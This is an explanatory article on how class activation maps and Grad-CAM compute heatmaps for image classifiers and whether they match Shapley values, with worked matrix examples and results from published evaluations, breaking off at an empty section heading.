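# Class activation maps and Grad-CAM: what they compute and whether they approximate Shapley values

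## Image classifiers, heatmaps and the Shapley value

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap over a photograph that shows which parts supported an image classifier's decision for one class, such as "dog" or "wolf". *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for networks with one kind of final layer. Grad-CAM followed in 2017 and works on a much wider range of networks because it takes its weights from gradients. Both maps take little compute and are widely used. Researchers usually call them heuristics because parts of the method have no derivation.

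In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing proceeds among people who worked together and contributed different things. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues that CAM computes a Shapley value and that related methods approximate one. In this argument, regions of the image play the role of the people, and the class score that of the proceeds.

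### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional neural network might take in a photograph of a dog, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, and pass it through a stack of layers, most of which consist of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, often 3 high and 3 wide. It slides across its input, and at each position the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The network then applies a nonlinear function to each sum, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's feature map, or activation map, and each number in it is an activation. Once training has set the weights, one filter may produce large activations at vertical edges, and another, deeper in the network, at things shaped like ears.

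A layer has many filters, each producing a feature map, or channel, with index $k$. Pooling layers between convolutional layers shrink the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block, so the deeper maps are coarser. In the versions of two standard networks, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, that Zhou and colleagues adapted for CAM, the last convolutional layer has 1,024 channels on a 14 by 14 grid. A position, with index $j$, is one cell of that grid taken across all the channels, so there are 196 positions, each with 1,024 activations. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each position lines up with a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but its activations depend on a much larger area because every convolution combines neighbouring cells.

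The head is whatever lies between the chosen feature maps and the class score. In these networks it is short. Global average pooling (GAP) replaces each feature map by its mean, which leaves 1,024 numbers, and a linear layer forms a weighted sum of them for each class. The sum for class $c$ is the logit $y^c$. Softmax then turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(y^{c'})}$$

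With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are roughly 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Each probability depends on every logit, so a region of the photograph can make "dog" more probable by lowering the logit for "cat", without changing the logit for "dog". Grad-CAM normally uses the logit rather than the probability.

This whole computation, from pixels to score, is one forward pass.

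### What a gradient measures

The gradient of the class score with respect to an activation, $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_j$, is the change in the score per unit of change in that activation, for a change small enough. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. When many activations change slightly at once, their effects add up. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, build their analysis of heatmaps on this first-order rule, which in the present notation reads

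$$\Delta y^c \approx \sum_k \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_j}\, \Delta A^k_j .$$

A layer of 14 by 14 positions and 1,024 channels has about 200,000 activations, so nudging them one at a time would be slow. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients in training, finds all the derivatives in a single sweep from the score back to the layer, called a backward pass.

The gradient describes the effect of small changes to an activation, whereas sharing out credit involves the effect of removing it entirely, and the two can differ. Suppose a score rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, yet setting the activation to zero would lower the score by 1. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant (an affine head), the slope is the same everywhere, so the gradient predicts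 the effect of removal. Otherwise, there is no such guarantee.

### Finding the object and explaining the decision

CAM and its relatives assign one number to each position in a grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph and colours in. To read this heatmap as an explanation is to take the hot regions as the ones that supported the score, which is a claim about the classifier. It is easy to confuse this with a claim about the photograph, such as that the hot region contains a dog, because a good classifier mostly relies on the dog to recognise one.

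Zhou and colleagues described CAM as showing the regions that a network used to identify a class, but they scored it as a way of finding objects. They kept the part of the map above 20% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and compared this with annotated boxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For 42.9% of images in the test set of the 2014 ImageNet contest, all five allowed guesses had the wrong label or location. A more elaborate rule for choosing boxes reduced this to 37.1%. AlexNet, which was trained with boxes, had an error of 34.2%. This is a strong result for a network trained only on labels, but it doesn't directly test whether the map shows what the network used.

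That other property is called faithfulness. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an explanation reflects the model's true rationale, and notes that accuracy in locating objects is not a substitute for it.

When a classifier relies on the background, a heatmap that is faithful to it will highlight areas outside the object. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained such a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. A faithful heatmap for "wolf" therefore has to highlight the snow, which lowers any score based on a box around the animal.

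In the same experiment, 27 graduate students looked at ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The explanations came from LIME, the paper's own method, which is not a CAM. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. A map that highlighted only the animal would have looked better but hidden the classifier's reliance on snow.

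The effect also appears when the training set is less thoroughly rigged. Waterbirds is a standard test set in which the label is the type of bird, landbird or waterbird, and the background is either land or water. Of its 4,795 training images, 240 break the usual pairing, with a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) found that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reached 93.6% accuracy overall after ordinary training but 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they left the 240 exceptions out of training, the figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. Guessing between the two classes would give about 50%, so on the worst combination the background was outweighing the bird.

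Real cases are usually less clear. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI slices from 233 patients. It classified about 95% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour on only 7% of those slices. A training method that encourages consistent heatmaps raised this to 13%. Earlier work had predicted the tumour type in this collection from cues outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. So perhaps the heatmaps are right and the network uses those cues.

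The heatmaps' low resolution could also explain why they miss tumours. In a different MRI collection, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that pituitary tumours cover 1.4% of the image on average, which is less than one cell of an 8 by 8 feature map. A map that coarse will often miss such a small target, whatever the network relies on. Akter and colleagues leave open whether cues outside the tumour contributed.

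Comparing larger tumours partly avoids the resolution problem. Gliomas and meningiomas occupy similar numbers of cells in the second collection, 2.5 and 3.0 on average. Yet Grad-CAM put 3.0 times as much heat on the typical meningioma as an evenly spread map would, and only 1.3 times as much on the typical glioma. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that this is because gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue, and the swelling outside the annotated outline may help the classifier. They did not test this separately. If it is correct, a map that accurately shows what the classifier used would score lower because some of that evidence lies outside the outline.

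A map can also fail in the opposite way, by finding an object without explaining the network's output. Cai took a photograph of a cat and a dog and requested heatmaps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, which the network rated the least likely class. An orchid map that highlights the animals shows where they are, but hardly any evidence for an orchid. Cai criticizes many CAM variants, including Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, for conflating location with explanation in this way.

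### The Shapley value

Faithfulness, as defined so far, means that a map reflects what the model used. This definition doesn't determine how much credit each region deserves when several matter jointly, but the Shapley value could.

A cooperative game consists of a set $D$ of $n$ players and a payoff $U(S)$ for every subset $S$ of them. Such a subset is a coalition, and the empty one counts too. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

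$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the player's marginal contribution, or how much the payoff changes when $i$ joins the coalition $S$. If the players enter a room one by one in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that the players already inside when $i$ enters are exactly the members of $S$. This happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders, because the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ sequences and the players after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$. The formula therefore averages what $i$ adds on arrival over all orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this average as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

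In a simple two-player game, each player earns 0 alone, and the two earn 2 together. Whichever player enters first adds 0, and the other adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives each player a Shapley value of 1.

Simpler rules fail even here. If each player gets what they would earn alone, the total is 0. If each gets what the group would lose without them, both get 2, which adds up to twice what there is to share. Neither rule can split the 2 that the players earn only together.

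The Shapley value satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to $U(D) - U(\emptyset)$, the payoff with everyone minus the payoff with no one.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal credit.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game's payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs of two other games, each player's credit is the same weighted sum of their credits in those games.

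In the two-player game, efficiency and symmetry are enough to determine the answer of 1 each. For games in general, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The claim about CAM is worth checking because, if a heatmap's numbers are Shapley values, anyone who accepts the axioms and the game has a reason to accept those exact numbers, whether or not they like the picture. Someone still has to choose the players and decide what it means for one of them to be absent. If a map's credits don't add up to the payoff, the map cannot be the Shapley value of that game.

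### What exact computation costs

The Shapley value is hard to compute exactly because it sums over coalitions. With $n$ players there are $2^n$ coalitions, and for a neural network each payoff takes at least one forward pass. With 20 players, this takes about a million passes. A coarse 7 by 7 grid of image regions has 49 players and about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ coalitions, which would take around 1,800 years at 10,000 passes a second.

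*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) nonetheless made the Shapley value a standard tool for explaining models. In its framework, SHAP, the players are the model's input features, such as pixels or image regions, and a coalition's payoff is the expected prediction when only those features are known. Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations in which the prediction is a constant plus one credit per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties closely related to the axioms above. They also proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values by evaluating the model on a sample of coalitions and fitting a weighted linear regression to the results. Coalitions with almost no players or almost all of them get the most weight, and the regression coefficients are the estimated credits. Kernel SHAP avoids evaluating every coalition, but it still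 needs many forward passes for each image.

One class of models escapes the cost altogether. If the model is a weighted sum, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, then a feature adds the same amount whichever others are already present, and every order of arrival gives the same answer. Assuming the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee could read the values straight off the weights:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]).$$

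No coalition needs evaluating, however many features there are.

Recent work on exact computation suggests that the difficulty depends only partly on the number of players. Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks in general is #P-hard, which computer scientists regard as harder than the better-known NP-hard. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) ran a standard program that enumerates every coalition, and it ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card when there were more than $2^{20}$ coalitions. Their own algorithm puts upper and lower bounds on the payoffs of whole families of coalitions at once and splits a family only when its bounds are too loose. It found the exact values in 34 seconds for a small handwritten-digit network with an 8 by 8 grid of regions, which gives $2^{64}$ coalitions.

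It could do so because the payoff was constant across many of the coalitions. For a linear model, the same algorithm finishes at its first step. But on three data tables with fewer than 60 features, it failed to produce even tight bounds. Apparently a huge game can take little computation to solve when the payoff has a simple enough structure.

To relate CAM to the Shapley value, Cai treats each position of the feature maps as a player and the class score as the payoff. A 14 by 14 grid gives 196 players and about $10^{59}$ coalitions, too many to enumerate, yet the heatmap takes only one forward and one backward pass. The part of the network after the feature maps may be simple enough for this shortcut to give exact Shapley values, as it does for a weighted sum. Or the heatmap may measure something else that only resembles shared credit.

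## Computing a CAM and a Grad-CAM map step by step

CAM and Grad-CAM both give each channel a single weight, multiply the channel's feature map by it, and add up the results position by position. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on methods of this family and wrote their common form as

$$L^c = h\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr),$$

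where $A^k$ is the feature map of channel $k$, $\alpha_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $h$ is usually a ReLU.

### CAM

CAM needs a network with the short head described earlier: global average pooling, then a single linear layer with a weight $w_k^c$ for each channel $k$ and class $c$. The procedure is:

1. Run the photograph through the network and store the feature maps that enter the pooling.
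2. Choose a class $c$ and look up its weights $w_k^c$.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them up, which gives $M_j^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_j^k$ at position $j$.
4. Rescale the map, enlarge it to the size of the photograph and lay it on top.

This works because pooling and weighting are both sums, so their order doesn't matter. With $Z$ positions and no constant term,

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \Bigl(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j A_j^k\Bigr) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j \sum_k w_k^c A_j^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j M_j^c .$$

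The logit is therefore the mean of the map. Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a sum rather than a mean, which removes the $1/Z$. They also set the constant term, or bias, to zero because it made little or no difference to classification. If a network has a bias, the map omits it because it isn't tied to any position.

A small example has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

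Suppose the weights for "dog" are 3 and 1, with no bias. The pooled values are 1 and 2, so the logit is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$. The map is

$$M = 3A^1 + 1A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map's entries add up to 20, and their mean is 5, as expected. The top left entry is the largest because channel 1 has three times the weight of channel 2, even though channel 2 has twice as much total activation.

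### Grad-CAM

In a network such as VGG-16, several layers with ReLUs between them separate the feature maps from the logits, so no single weight connects a channel to a class. To use CAM on such a network, Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by using the average gradient in place of the missing weight:

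1. Run the photograph through the network and store the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Choose a class and run a backward pass from its score $y^c$ to that layer. This gives the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A_j^k$ for every activation.
3. Average the gradients over the positions of each channel:
$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_j^k}.$$
4. Form the weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k$.
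5. Apply a ReLU to the result.
6. Rescale, enlarge and overlay the map, as for CAM.

In the example, an activation in channel 1 first enters a mean of four numbers, which the linear layer then multiplies by 3. Raising it by 1 therefore raises the logit by 0.75, at whichever position it sits. The corresponding figure for channel 2 is 0.25. Averaging equal numbers changes nothing, so the weighted sum is

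$$0.75A^1 + 0.25A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No entries are negative, so the ReLU removes nothing. The entries add up to 5, the whole logit, which makes it possible to read them as Shapley values.

The ReLU does matter for some other classes. If the weights for "cat" are −1 and 2, the logit for "cat" is 3, and the weighted sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{which the ReLU turns into} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

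Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted only the features that raise the score, and expected negative regions to belong to other classes. When they left it out, the error in an object localization test rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They also reversed the sign of the gradients before the ReLU to map the regions that count against the class. For "cat", this map would highlight only the top left position. Other researchers have objected to both the ReLU and the averaging.

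### Why the two maps coincide

The example is a case of a general result. Suppose the network pools each feature map into its mean $F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j A_j^k$ and then computes $y^c = \sum_k w_k^c F^k + b^c$. The activation $A_j^k$ affects the logit only through $F^k$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_j^k} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k}\,\frac{\partial F^k}{\partial A_j^k} = w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{Z}.$$

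The right-hand side doesn't depend on $j$. The average over positions is then also $w_k^c / Z$, and

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k = \frac{1}{Z}M^c .$$

Before the ReLU, then, Grad-CAM equals CAM divided by the number of positions. The bias drops out because it is constant.

Selvaraju and colleagues gave essentially this proof and pointed out that rescaling the map for display removes the factor $1/Z$. The main text of their 2016 version omits the factor and equates the two sets of weights. The omission doesn't change the displayed map, but it matters if the entries need to add up to the logit. In the example, CAM's entries add up to four times the logit.

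The proof requires that only a mean and a linear layer follow the feature maps. In an unmodified VGG-16, the gradient can differ between positions in the same channel, and averaging removes those differences.

### From the grid to the picture

Neither map is yet a picture. Software usually rescales the entries to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the smallest and dividing by the largest of the results. Both maps for "dog" then become

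$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.33 \\ 0.33 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, often by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The centre of the photograph is equally far from all four cells and gets about 0.42, a value that none of them has. The network produced only the grid, so the smooth contours of the finished heatmap come from the interpolation. Finally, the software converts the values to colours, typically on a scale from blue to red, and blends them with the photograph.

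Rescaling discards the strength of the evidence. If every activation in the example were a hundred times smaller, the logit would fall from 5 to 0.05, but the heatmap would look the same.

As evidence of Grad-CAM's robustness, Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted them. That is useful for locating a dog, but someone who saw only the heatmap could not tell that the network gave "boxer" almost no probability.

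### Which class and which score

Each class has its own map, so the user has to pick one. The map for the predicted class concerns the network's decision, while the map for the true class concerns the evidence it found for the right answer. Cai uses the predicted class. Evaluating maps for the true class mixes the classifier's mistakes into the explanation's score, and the true class is often unknown outside a test set. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the map for "hammerhead" highlighted the tail, whereas the maps for correctly classified sharks covered the whole body. The misplaced highlighting gives a user some reason to doubt the prediction and a hint about where the confusion arose.

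For a misclassified image, it helps to compute maps for both the predicted class and the correct class, as Selvaraju and colleagues did. Grad-CAM also works with any output that has a gradient, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question. When a model was asked the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap.

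The user must also choose between the logit, which is more usual, and the probability, which also depends on the other classes' logits. A probability map for "remote control" therefore also reflects evidence that the object doesn't look like a cat, as the pytorch_grad_cam tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace 🤗 Image Classification Models* points out.

Cai worked out exactly how the two maps are related. If $E_c$ is the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class $c$ before the ReLU, the corresponding map for the probability is

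$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = P_c \sum_{c' \neq c} P_{c'}\,(E_c - E_{c'}).$$

In the example, with "dog" and "cat" as the only classes, the logits of 5 and 3 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The probability map for "dog" is then

$$0.88 \times 0.12 \times \left[\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\right] \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & -0.10 \\ -0.10 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

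and after the ReLU only the top left position remains. The top right and bottom left positions support "dog", but they support "cat" twice as strongly. So the logit map shows what raised the score for "dog", and the probability map shows what favoured "dog" over "cat".

Both the logit map and the probability map can mislead. On a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, Cai's logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, while the probability map didn't. But when the network gives the class a probability near 1, the other probabilities in the formula are close to zero, and so is the whole probability map. ResNet-18 gave one photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and only the logit map highlighted the animal. (Rescaling would recover the probability map in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can hide differences this small.) Cai proposes a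 method called ReST, which explains the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability, $y^c + \ln P_c$. Its map subtracts the maps of competing classes but keeps a full copy of the logit map, so it doesn't vanish.

### Which layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommended the last convolutional layers as the best compromise, because the filters there respond to things like parts of objects and the maps keep the spatial layout that fully connected layers lose. The maps got progressively worse when they used earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet.

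"The last convolutional layer" is ambiguous because, in a network such as ResNet, a normalisation step and a ReLU usually come between the last convolution and the pooling. The proof above covers the output of that ReLU, just before GAP, but not the output of the convolution itself, because a ReLU passes a gradient back only where its input was positive.

To see the effect, suppose that the ReLU in the example received

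$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 4 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its output is still $A^1$ and $A^2$, and the logit is still 5. But the gradient in channel 1 is now 0.75 at one position and zero at the other three, so its average falls to 0.1875. The average for channel 2 falls to 0.125. Grad-CAM on these maps gives 0.5 at the top left and 0.125 at each neighbouring position. The ratio between them is now 4 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, although the network and the photograph are the same.

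The difference also shows up in real networks. Cai multiplied photographs by their heatmaps, so that mostly the highlighted parts remained, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, counting any rise as zero. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the average fall was 13.8% with the layer before GAP and 16.9% with the last convolution. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, is identical to Grad-CAM at the layer before GAP, but its average fall at the last convolution was 18.0%. When comparing Grad-CAM results from two papers, it therefore helps to check which layer each paper used.

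### What changes for transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps at its final layers. Hugging Face's *Swin Transformer* describes a model that cuts the image into patches and combines information between them by self-attention, a form of averaging whose weights depend on the content of the patches. The model applies self-attention within small windows and shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders.

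The base version of Swin typically ends with a list of 49 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. To compute a heatmap, software rearranges the list into a 7 by 7 grid with 1,024 channels, and the procedure continues as before. Both pytorch_grad_cam and MMClassification's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* use the output of the final normalisation layer. Swin averages the vectors after this layer and feeds the result to a linear classifier, so Grad-CAM is again CAM divided by the number of positions. Unlike ReLU outputs, these activations can be negative, and a negative activation in a channel with a negative weight increases the heatmap's value at that position.

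The choice of layer matters much more here than in ResNet. With the final normalisation layer of the smallest Swin model, the average fall on Cai's measure was 31.9% for Grad-CAM, against 73.2% for maps with random channel weights. With the first normalisation layer of the last block, which puts self-attention between the feature maps and the score, Grad-CAM did not beat the random weights on Cai's three main measures. Cai suggests that self-attention is too complex for the simple approximations behind these methods.

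The original Vision Transformer (ViT) needs one more adjustment. It adds an extra vector, the class token, to the patch vectors, and the classifier uses only the class token. The patch vectors output by the last block therefore don't affect the score, so their gradients are exactly zero and the map is blank. The user has to choose a layer before the last self-attention step and drop the class token before arranging the remaining vectors in a grid. In one of pytorch_grad_cam's examples, the 145 vectors consist of one class token and 144 patch vectors, which form a 12 by 12 grid.

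### What the original papers tested

In 2015, Zhou and colleagues tested CAM mainly on weakly supervised localization, finding objects with a network trained only on image labels. They removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet and VGGnet and some later layers from GoogLeNet, added a convolutional layer, GAP and a linear layer, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. These changes increased the share of validation images for which the top prediction was wrong, from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%.

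On the same images, the modified GoogLeNet's localization error with five guesses was 43.0%, about the same as on the test set. An earlier method, which used the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, had an error of 50.6% on GoogLeNet. The original GoogLeNet already had average pooling and classified better, but its localization error was 49.3%, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to its coarser 7 by 7 grid. They also trained a version with max pooling, which had an error of 45.3%. They had expected max pooling to localize worse than average pooling, because one distinctive part of an object can produce a high maximum, while a high mean requires activation across more of the object.

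A second experiment used photographs of 200 bird species. Boxes drawn from the maps matched the annotated boxes on 41.0% of the images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Two boxes matched if their shared area was at least half of their combined area. Cropping the photographs to the CAM boxes raised species recognition accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%, and cropping to the annotated boxes raised it to 70.5%. So the highlighted regions held much of the information that identifies a species. But Zhou and colleagues trained a new classifier on the crops, so this doesn't show that the original classifier relied on those regions.

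Selvaraju and colleagues ran the ImageNet test in 2016 on an unmodified VGG-16, keeping the part of each map above 15% of its maximum.

| Method | Localization error, first guess | Localization error, five guesses | Classification error, first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM on modified VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Pixel gradients on VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |

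Grad-CAM's narrow lead in first-guess localization seems to come from better classification. A box counts only if the label is right. Among correctly labelled images, CAM placed about 64% of the boxes correctly and Grad-CAM about 62%. Grad-CAM's main advantage was that it didn't require retraining the network or giving up accuracy.

The paper also tests faithfulness directly. On 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the ranking in each heatmap. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak, so its heatmaps explain little of the variation in the effect of covering a patch.

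The human studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a detailed pixel-level map from another method, guided backpropagation. In the first study, 43 online workers saw visualizations of photographs that contained two kinds of object. Each visualization was made for one of the two kinds, and the workers had to say which. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone, while guessing would give 50%. Adding the heatmap helped, but people still often misread the result.

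In the second study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16 on photographs that both had classified correctly. They saw one visualization from each network and rated, from −2 to 2, which network seemed more reliable, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so most of the preference for VGG-16 was there without the heatmap. Workers can also prefer a network because its pictures look tidier, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether the maps were faithful.

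Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to look for a fault in a classifier. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to check the training images. They found a gender bias, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%, and in their examples the new maps highlighted things like a white coat and a stethoscope. Balancing the images might have helped just as much if the maps had been wrong, so the improvement doesn't confirm that the maps were right.

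## The steps of Grad-CAM that lack a derivation

Selvaraju and colleagues supported the steps of Grad-CAM by arguing for what each one should achieve and by measuring localization error. Neither the arguments nor the measurements show that each value in the map is the correct credit for its position, so researchers call the method a heuristic. Four steps are open to question: averaging the gradients over a channel, discarding negative values, using a single layer, and rescaling each map to its own range.

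### Averaging the gradients over a channel

Selvaraju and colleagues described the averaged gradient as a "partial linearization" of the network after the feature maps. Linearization replaces a complicated function with a weighted sum. A full linearization would keep a separate gradient for every activation, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients into one number per channel. The averaging loses nothing when GAP follows the feature maps, because the gradients within a channel are then equal. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) suggest that the pooling in CAM probably inspired this averaging.

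For networks without GAP, the main support for averaging the gradients is a localization test. The error was 59.65% with the average gradient, 59.96% with the largest gradient in each channel, and 58.19% with the average of the absolute values. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the plain average despite its higher error than absolute values. They thought the maps from absolute values looked a bit worse, and pointed out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map that confuses classes. Their choice seems reasonable, but they judged the quality of the maps by eye.

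A very small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a layer has one channel with two positions. The activation is 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and the class score is simply the left activation, so the right one has no effect. The gradients are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this average, while HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

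$$\text{Grad-CAM: } (0.5 \times 1,\; 0.5 \times 5) = (0.5,\; 2.5), \qquad \text{HiResCAM: } (1 \times 1,\; 0 \times 5) = (1,\; 0).$$

Grad-CAM gives the position that doesn't matter five times as much heat as the one that does. We can compute Shapley values by treating the two positions as players and setting an absent player's activation to zero. The payoff is then 1 if the left position is present and 0 otherwise. The right position never changes the payoff, so it is a dummy player with a Shapley value of 0, and the left position gets 1. HiResCAM matches these values. Grad-CAM violates the dummy axiom by giving the right position heat, and it violates efficiency because its entries add up to 3 while the total payoff is 1.

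Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence. If a single feature map has activations 3 and 1, and the score is the first minus the second, then the score is 2 and the gradients are 1 and −1. The gradients average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 3 and −1, which add up to the score.

Draelos and Carin point out that multiplying a whole feature map by one number preserves the relative sizes of its entries and either keeps all their signs or reverses all of them. The weighted map therefore cannot show differences in how the rest of the network treats two positions in the same channel.

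Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues worked out how much of the gradient this step loses. They arrange the gradients in a matrix $G$ with one row per position and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces every entry in a column with the column's mean, which assumes that all channels share one flat spatial pattern. The singular value decomposition can instead find the shared pattern and channel weights that minimize the total squared error. Grad-CAM's error is never smaller than this minimum, and equals it only when a flat pattern fits best.

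On real images, the best single pattern accounted for 30–35% of the sum of the squared gradients, so Grad-CAM's flat pattern must miss at least about 65%. This is a large loss, but it matters only to the extent that the gradients are a good guide to credit.

### Discarding negative values

The main evidence for the ReLU is that localization was much worse without it. This shows that positive values alone mark the object better, but evidence against a class also affects the network's score for that class.

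The alternative is to keep the signs and show evidence for and against in different colours, which would also preserve the total. In the earlier example, the entries of the "cat" map before the ReLU were −1, 2, 2 and 0, which sum to the logit of 3. After the ReLU they sum to 4. So the ReLU can break efficiency even in a GAP network, where the averaging is harmless.

Software does not always apply the ReLU at the same point. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations apply it to each gradient before averaging:

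$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_j^k}\Bigr).$$

These implementations still use the name Grad-CAM, although their maps can be quite different from the original method's. In the example with gradients of 1 and −1, the channel's weight becomes 0.5 instead of zero, and the map becomes 1.5 and 0.5. The right position now appears to support the class, although it lowers the score.

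### Using a single layer

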